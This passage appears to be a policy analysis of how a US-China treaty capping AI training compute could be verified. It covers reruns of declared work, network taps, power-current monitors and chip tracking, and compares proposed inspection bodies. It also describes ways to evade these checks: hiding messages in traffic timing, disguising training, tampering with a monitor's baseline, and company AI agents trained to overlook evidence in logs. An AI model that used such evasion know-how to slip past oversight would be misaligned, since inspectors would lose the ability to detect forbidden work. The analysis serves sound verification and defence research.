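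The earlier example of a treaty cap shows how a secret run could take only about 1 per cent of a company's computing work. A site with 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a secret run of 10^26 would take about a third of its work. Ten random reruns would give inspectors a 98 per cent chance of finding part of it. If the company spread the run evenly over 30 such sites, it would take only about 1 per cent of their combined work, and the inspectors would need about 300 reruns.

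### Are the records complete?

The calculation assumes that every piece of work is in the records. Suppose Washington sees a 20 per cent chance that China is misdeclaring 1 per cent of its work. If 300 reruns all match, it should lower its estimate to about 1 per cent. But if it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a cheating China would keep the forbidden work out of the records, the same result should lower its estimate only to about 12 per cent. More reruns would barely help, because they can sample only recorded work.

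Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device to make the records more complete. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash of everything passing in or out. The owner would keep the data, and the inspectors would get the hashes. An optical splitter would send the owner a copy of everything going to the inspectors, so the owner could check that the device was not leaking secrets.

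A cheat might hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of its packets. The device would therefore change the timing and overwrite those parts with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers, the other might suspect that they contained a hidden message, so the two sides would choose them together. Each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them. As long as one side chose at random, the other could not steer the result.

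The device would not directly stop someone from training a forbidden model inside the data centre, but it would make the model harder to send out over the cables. Someone could still carry it out on a disk, so guards would have to search people and equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved engineering problems for taps on the links between chips, such as whether splitting the light leaves the signal too weak. It is also unclear whether factories could make enough of the equipment in time.

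### Honest sampling and faithful reruns

The owner must not be able to predict which segments the inspectors will choose, or it could misdeclare only the others. The inspectors should therefore choose after the owner has committed to its records. But inspectors who could choose freely might pick the most commercially valuable work. Choosing the segments with jointly generated random numbers, as for the network device, would protect both sides.

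The owner also has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Otherwise it could escape a check by claiming to have lost the relevant data, so the agreement should specify how inspectors must treat missing data.

Reruns also have to reproduce the original work closely enough. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the answer. If a chip kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 0.8, and 100.8 would round to 101. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) explain that the same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or even in repeated runs on the same chip.

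Inspectors therefore cannot demand that every number match exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which a client uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the recorded data, then reruns the calculation inside a protected part of a computer and accepts small numerical differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check the text a model produces. A model writes one word fragment at a time and gives each possible next fragment a score. In the simplest setting it always picks the fragment with the highest score, so the checker recalculates the scores and confirms that the recorded fragment ranks first. If the model picks partly at random, the checker also needs the random numbers it used. The method requires the model's weights, so for a secret model it would have to run at a site the owner trusted.

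The more difference the inspectors accept, the more likely they are to miss a false segment. If a rerun exposed a false segment only half the time, 300 reruns would have a 78 per cent chance of catching the cheat in the 1 per cent example. The inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95 per cent.

If inspectors accept too little difference, they will accuse honest owners. Suppose one honest segment in 1,000 fails to match because of a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking program. An inspection with 300 reruns would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one mismatch even if the owner had declared everything truthfully. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as a deliberate violation. But if an owner could always blame a malfunction, cheating would carry little risk. He wants the two sides to measure typical errors before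 deployment and to agree on what follows a mismatch, with each step requiring more disclosure until they can attribute the mismatch to error or cheating.

Cankaya also argues that the checks do not have to be perfect, because a government hiding its cheating has to escape every one of them. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss were ten times the gain, a detection chance above 10 per cent would be enough. But here the gain might be a decisive lead in AI, and it is hard to think of a penalty ten times as large that either government would accept in advance.

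A zero-knowledge proof could make reruns unnecessary. It is a mathematical proof that a computation followed certain rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret data. Inspectors would not have to trust the owner's hardware either. But producing the proofs takes a lot of computation, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats as the main problem for hardware to solve. According to the same article, protected areas on chips are much faster but require trust in the manufacturer, and methods that need less computation, such as fingerprints of a model's internal activity, give only statistical assurance. Cankaya would replace the reruns with proofs if proofs become practical.

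### Chips that nobody declared

Even perfect reruns would reveal nothing about a secret data centre. On the assumptions in the earlier example, about 8,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification that could together cover both declared and undeclared work:

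| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors have to trust the suppliers, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
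| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate a site's total work, and reruns check the declared part | Inspectors need new sensors and probably separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
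| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The three technical layers work at data centres that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, inspectors would rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These methods already exist, but their detection rates are uncertain. Suppose each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret site. If these chances were independent, at least one method would succeed 66 per cent of the time. But staff who were too loyal or frightened to report a violation would probably also lie in interviews. If whistleblowing and interviews always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance for all three methods would be only 51 per cent.

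Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers can spread a training run over many small data centres but nearly all advanced chips come through a few suppliers. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and use cameras to check that none leave. Servers in known places could also help verify where new chips are by sending them signals and timing the replies. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by cable. This location check fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

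For chips at known sites, Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can travel between groups of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes little data, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run, in which groups have to exchange huge updates. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cables, but not read the company's code.

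If a tip or a missing shipment pointed to a secret site, inspectors would have to go there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. RAND researchers think the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect cheats to find ways around the technical layers until much more research is done.

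### What engineers had demonstrated by December 2026

The clearest experimental results come from measuring the electric current of a single AI chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip was training or running one of 17 AI models, doing work unrelated to AI, or idle. Their program distinguished training, running and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip periodically stops to update the model's weights, which changes the current.

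Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, and tested each against a program that had learned from the other three. The program caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the hardest one it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent after they added another check. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so training with the slowest would take more than three times as long. A determined state would probably find better disguises, and Gargiulo and Kulp do not claim to have tested them all.

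An external sensor is harder to fool than the chip's own readings, which the owner could falsify because the owner's software reports them. But those readings need no extra equipment, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to reach about 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip.

In November, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that needed no examples of cheating, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The monitor learned the pattern of current that one H200 draws during permitted work and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Over a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The AI model was very small, with 168 million weights, and all the episodes used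 the same kind of disguise.

A large data centre would need a much lower false-alarm rate. If 100,000 chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but inspectors would still need some way to combine the readings from many chips.

Kimpson also found that the monitor depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When the recording left out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which at least showed that something was wrong. But if the owner had tampered with the recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of failure. Inspectors could test the monitor with a known training run, but this would not expose every kind of tampering, so they would also have to supervise the original recording closely.

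Other groups are trying to combine such methods into working systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a recomputation pilot that uses network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. The firm says the pilot is under way but gives no results. It wrote this after 28 July 2026, when leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

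Lucid Computing, a startup, plans a tougher trial at a government-funded research institute. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in two servers. Lucid's equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plan beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Outsiders will therefore have more reason to believe the results than if Lucid tested its own equipment. A Chinese laboratory could still add attacks that a European one might not think of.

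Lucid aims to estimate the chips' work from their power use to within 10 per cent. At the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, a 10 per cent error could hide about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is below the cap of 10^26, but four such sites could together hide a run that exceeds it.

Lucid Computing also offers researchers free access to a California test site for monitoring equipment. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the site had one cabinet installed, and AI chips were under consideration but not guaranteed.

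These projects are much smaller than the data centres a treaty would cover. Lucid Computing says that its European system will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a status review by Amodo that rated physical security, the security of recomputation servers and checks on installed network taps as "not on track". According to the review, nobody had begun to test a recomputation system by attacking it.

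## Bodies proposed for the United States and China, measured against the record

The table shows the earlier verifiers' grades on the five tests. Several grades are debatable because some of these bodies did well on a test in one period and badly in another.

| Verifier | Independence | Competence | Access with secrecy | Legitimacy | Survival in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean armistice commission | Weak: half its members shielded one side | Weak: too few sites | Weak: hosts withheld records | Mixed: both armies agreed, South Korea did not | Weak: inspections ended within three years |
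| UNSCOM in Iraq | Weak: a member government spied through it | Strong | Wide access, poor secrecy | Weak: Iraq agreed under threat, and the Security Council later split | Weak |
| UNMOVIC in Iraq | Strong | Good, but unfinished | Strong, under threat of war | Mixed | Weak: war ended its work |
| IAEA | Inspectors strong, board political | Strong on declared material | Strong at civilian plants only | Wide but unequal | Mixed: it lost most access in Iran |
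| Warhead measurement | Untested | Promising in trials | Strong in design | No agreement adopted it | Weak: governments lost interest |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | Laboratories strong, council political | Strong, with blind tests | Strong at declared plants | Wide, but split over Syria | Strong |
| Nuclear-test network | Strong: members get the raw data | Strong for large explosions only | Easy: sensors work from abroad | Wide, though the treaty is not in force | Strong so far |
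| American audit inspectors in China | Weak from China's side | Strong | Strong since 2022 | Mixed: companies wanted American investors | Untested |
| Huawei centre in Britain | Better than its funding suggested | Strong | Good, after years of gaps | Britain only | Mixed: American sanctions hampered it |
| METR and other AI evaluators | Fair towards companies, weak towards Washington | Untested against deception | Deep in places | Weak: no mandate from either government | Weak |

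The IAEA, the chemical weapons inspectorate and the nuclear-test network have all operated for nearly three decades or longer. They routinely deal with many countries, so a government can cooperate without seeming to admit that it is under suspicion. They answer narrow questions that their members agreed on in advance. All their members fund them, so one angry government can hurt them but would struggle to close them.

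The three verification bodies differ most in who decides whether a country has complied. Governments vote on this in the IAEA's board and in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, while each government judges the data from the nuclear test monitoring network for itself. Voting has produced clearer verdicts but also more bitterness.

These bodies may have lasted less because of good rules than because their access to sensitive sites is limited. The United States and China can keep their most sensitive sites from the IAEA, the American president can refuse chemical weapons inspectors, and nobody can yet inspect a suspected nuclear test site. An AI verifier would have to ask both powers almost immediately for access to what they most want to hide.

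Most proposals for such a verifier follow one of four designs. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, a new international agency could do the checking, the two governments could send secret models to a neutral data centre, or each country could have a national institute test its own companies with shared methods. The table's last row describes the simplest version of the fourth design.

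| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | What the verifier sees | Who decides | Who can expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Each government, its own inspectors | Not settled | Messages, code, logs, chip use, staff and machines | Probably each government | The host, by withdrawing access |
| Agency in MIRI's draft treaty | Both governments choose the head; each also sends inspectors | The two governments, at first | Code and data for larger training runs, the models, a register of chips | The agency, subject to either government's veto | Both governments together can recall the head |
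| Neutral data centre | A third state or an international body runs it; both governments vet the staff | Not settled | Machines see the model and the test; governments see an agreed result | Each government, from that result | Either government can refuse entry |
| Paired national institutes | Each government, its own institute | Each government | Their own country's secret models, and public ones from anywhere | Each government | Nobody, but either can stop sharing |

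### Rival inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could police a slowdown with the tools they already have. Under its plan, called whole-lab inspection, each country's inspectors could read, but not change, the messages, work logs, code and chip-use records of the other country's AI companies. They would also question staff and examine the machines. Much of the evidence already exists, because most AI companies log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes.

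This would help most with a limit on automated AI research, which looks hardest to verify from outside. An inspector could pick out the computing jobs using the most chips, read what the staff had asked for and ask them why. The inspector could also check how long AI agents had worked without supervision.

The obvious objection is that she would take home everything she learned. AI Frontiers answers that companies cannot keep their secrets anyway. Staff change employers and post breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a foreign government can bribe them, coerce them or hack the company. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon have the same methods.

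The strength of that answer depends on how much the inspectors would add to the leaks. If China already had a 60 per cent chance of stealing a particular American training method within a year, inspectors who were sure to learn it would add 40 percentage points. If the chance of theft were already 95 per cent, they would add only five. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. Leaks had evidently not closed the whole gap, though a shortage of chips in China could explain what remained just as well as secrecy could.

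The argument is also weaker for weights than for methods. A company can guard one file more closely than what hundreds of employees know, so an agreement could let inspectors read the logs without giving them access to the weights.

Harack and colleagues suggest barring human assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years after they serve, because their memories can't be wiped as a computer's can. This rule could not apply to whole-lab inspectors, who would already work for the rival state. American law is another obstacle, because a company needs an export licence to show export-controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States.

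AI Frontiers cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. The two countries allowed less access at former missile factories. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the site, but could not enter the site or look inside the vehicles.

The logs would also be far too long for people to read. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors direct the company's own AI agents to search them, or use trusted outside agents. A company that wanted to cheat could train its agents to overlook the evidence. Outside agents would be safer for the inspector, but the company would then have to let a rival's software read its files.

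If one government refused inspectors or later expelled them, AI Frontiers says the other could still slow its AI development with export controls, sabotage of its suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. That threat might persuade a reluctant government to sign, but it would also give that government a reason to suspect every inspector of scouting for an attack, as Iran did after inspected sites were bombed. In a quarrel, each side would probably expel the other's inspectors within days, leaving both unable to check on the other when they most needed to.

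### An agency with two masters

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much stricter than a cap of 10^26 operations. It bans training runs above 10^24 and requires approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so inspectors would have to deal with a lot of ordinary research.

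An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would appoint a director-general to a four-year term, renewable once. The director-general would head a technical body that reviews training plans, keeps a register of chips and proposes changes to the limits. Either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

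The technical body would leave much of the inspecting to the two governments. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve each larger training run in writing. The two countries would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In practice this is mutual inspection with a shared secretariat, so it only partly meets the test of independence.

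The draft improves on the Korean commission, where nothing happened when inspectors disagreed. Suppose each inspector would notice a forbidden technique 60 per cent of the time, but the Chinese inspector would never object to a Chinese run. If both had to object to stop a run, no forbidden Chinese run would be stopped. The draft instead requires both to approve a run, so the American would stop 60 per cent of the forbidden Chinese runs. But she could also hold up harmless Chinese research, and the article on training runs does not require her to give a reason.

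The same consensus requirement could severely limit the agency's investigations. The council must approve challenge inspections, and it needs consensus for any "proactive" decision. Unless the treaty exempted these inspections from that rule, an accused government could block one by itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking a challenge inspection takes the votes of three quarters of that treaty's council.

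The rules for chips are better. Each country would have 120 days to gather every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s into declared sites and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, which would close the gap that the Korean armistice left for scrapped tanks.

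Most of these chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that also includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement in an agency it helped run.

Only members of the council would pay for the agency. If the two governments paid equal shares, either could halve the budget by withholding its contribution. Both would also have to agree to a second term for the director-general, who would therefore have a reason not to offend either of them during the first. A single, longer term would remove that incentive, though the two governments could still leave the post empty by failing to agree on a successor.

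Companies would probably object most to a clause that lets the technical body ask for copies of a model during and after training. The draft promises strong security and forbids inspectors to remove data from the site. But the agency would still hold some of the most valuable files in both countries, which would make it a prime target for intelligence services. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

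A more modest international body might come first. On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for one in an open letter, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and keep a register of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep such systems cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

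This body would resemble the nuclear-test network more than the IAEA, because it could collect reports without ruling on guilt. Its public register could also supplement the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have announced, by letting other countries learn of incidents that neither power had mentioned. But foreign seismic stations can detect a nuclear test and not an accident at an AI company, so the register would depend on what companies, governments and victims chose to report.

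The press accounts describe the body's tasks but not its members, funding or voting rules. Experts also disagree about whether recent incidents call for such a body. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and attributes the incidents mostly to engineering failures. The letter is partly consistent with his view. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes its description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

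### A neutral data centre and its guards

Harack and colleagues would put the neutral data centre under a third state or an international institution, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. The United States and China would each check the equipment and staff, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both.

The host country could still seize the building by force. Each government might therefore keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside without asking the other. That would protect its secrets, but it would also let a government that expected a bad result end the test by destroying the devices. An agreement could require the model's owner to send the same model again within days, identified by the earlier cryptographic commitment, and count a refusal as a failure.

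Harack and colleagues also want several sites in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to shut one down. They suggest that the two powers might gradually move some of their ordinary AI work to such sites. A government that left the agreement would then lose the chips it used there. Even if both countries had equal shares of the chips, China would lose more by leaving, because it would find its chips harder to replace while American export controls remained in force.

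The hardest staffing problem is choosing who checks each side's tests for hidden spying questions, because those checks could also hide tricks and would need checkers of their own, without end. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors from neutral states might be allowed to see more than either rival could. Several countries could also develop their own secret checks and compare the results. If testers had to commit to their questions before learning how those questions would be checked, a tester who had hidden a spying question would have to either risk exposure or refuse a reasonable check.

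Neutral assessors would remember what they saw, and intelligence agencies would try to recruit them. Harack and colleagues would let an assessor send out only one yes or no for each judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside the building. The ban on later jobs makes more sense here than under whole-lab inspection, because these assessors would not work for either rival. In an extreme case, they might have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

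In theory, this design does best at combining access with secrecy. But it can test only the models delivered to it, so both countries would still have to let inspectors or trusted devices into their ordinary data centres. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They take no position on whether an international institution should run the verification. They say such institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. Two governments might need only a joint commission and a contract with the host.

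### National institutes that share their tests

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments build up to an international AI agency in five phases. They would begin with tests of frontier models and a network of national AI safety institutes, then agree on safeguards and monitor compliance with them, and finally hold trial inspections of data centres. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly calls for a body that brings national AI safety authorities together and might eventually audit each country's rules.

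If the United States and China did this, the American testing centre CAISI and a Chinese institute would each test their own country's secret models with methods they had developed together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices with China would be a step toward this. China would first have to choose an institute.

The institutes could begin by comparing their results on models with public weights. Suppose each drew 200 questions at random from a large bank they had agreed on, and the model could answer 60 per cent of the bank. By chance alone, their scores would usually differ by less than ten points. A gap of 20 points would mean they were running the test or marking the answers differently.

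Agreement on public models would not make either institute an honest judge of its own country's companies. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is cheating, and a 70 per cent chance that the Chinese institute would clear a Chinese company whatever it found. If an honest institute would catch 80 per cent of violations and make false accusations 5 per cent of the time, a clean report should lower Washington's suspicion only to about 16 per cent. Harack and colleagues call this reliance on the other country's institute indirect verification. They expect the inspected side to prefer it, because its secrets stay in the country, and the other side to want something more direct.

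Peer review goes one step further, with states sending groups of experts to inspect each other's compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, evaluates its members this way. American and Chinese experts could join experts from several other countries in such a group and examine how each institute tests models, without seeing the models.

A political quarrel would do less damage here, because neither side would have inspectors abroad to expel. The sharing might stop, but each institute would keep what it had learned. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear-test network worked in much the same way before their governments had a treaty. Harack and colleagues add that an agreement can start with one kind of inspector and gradually switch to another, so the institutes could train people for a neutral body that does not exist yet.

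### Which forum would each government accept?

In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration had already complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts were burdensome, promoted alien cultural agendas or had been "influenced by Chinese companies", as quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. That article describes a September 2025 appeal in which more than 200 people called for international limits on AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left before that deadline, the United States and China have not agreed to any such limits.

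Trump has been friendlier to arrangements between the two powers, such as the "joint guardrails" he mentioned after Shenzhen. He seems to object to many countries making rules for American companies. The paired institutes would fit his preference best, and MIRI's two-member council would fit it better than a UN agency.

China wants a wider forum, and its officials have long argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, EconoTimes reports. In Shenzhen he urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

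The UN gives China a veto in the Security Council and a chance to win support from developing countries that want access to AI. A council of only the United States and China would also give it a veto, but would be awkward for a government that says everyone should have a voice. Washington would have as much reason to doubt the staff of an organisation based in Shanghai as Beijing has to doubt METR's. China would similarly resist Belfield's plan, because it combines the international agency with a Washington-led AI partnership of American allies.

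The Trilateral Initiative on plutonium, in which two rivals planned to let an existing agency carry out inspections, is a possible model for a compromise. A similar AI agreement would have only two parties, which might satisfy Washington, while an inspectorate linked to the UN could satisfy Beijing. Neither government has publicly offered such an arrangement, and it would need an agency with the right skills, which the IAEA does not have.

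### Where to put a neutral site

Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar do business with both powers, which could make them suitable hosts for a neutral data centre, but all three belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that Singapore helped to found in December 2025. VOA reported that in mid-November 2026 they joined seven other members (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and Israel) in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

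The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also called for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", phrases that American officials often use about China. The State Department had said when it launched Pax Silica that the group was not meant to isolate any one country. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

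She did not say that China would reject these countries as hosts, but Beijing could object on practical grounds. A neutral site would regularly receive chips, spare parts and encrypted models. The host's customs and security services would handle these deliveries while cooperating with Washington on the movement of the same kinds of technology, and Chinese officials would want to know whether they passed on what they saw. The declaration also makes it harder for Britain to present itself as an impartial mediator, and it counts against India, which might otherwise have seemed a plausible host.

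Switzerland did not sign. It belongs to no military alliance, has long hosted UN bodies, and was the venue for the 2024 AI talks between the United States and China. Swiss officers' criticism of the United Nations Command in Korea is better evidence of independence than a declaration of neutrality, though Switzerland also wanted to leave the commission early.

China might have doubts about Switzerland too. In 2022 the Swiss adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. If a war over Taiwan led to Western sanctions on China, Switzerland might come under pressure to stop Chinese staff or equipment from reaching the site. The host agreement would have to exempt the data centre from sanctions in advance and keep Swiss police and intelligence officers out of it.

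Crypto AG is a more direct warning. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and in 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned it and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known since the 1990s. Buyers had trusted the equipment partly because it came from a neutral country, so Chinese engineers would have good reason to examine a data centre in Switzerland as suspiciously as one in the United States.

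With two sites, each government could propose one host and reject the other's choice only for stated reasons. The model's owner could then choose which site to use, because a company cannot take back leaked weights, while a tester can usually replace leaked questions. If a test contained weapons secrets, the tester would also have to accept the site.
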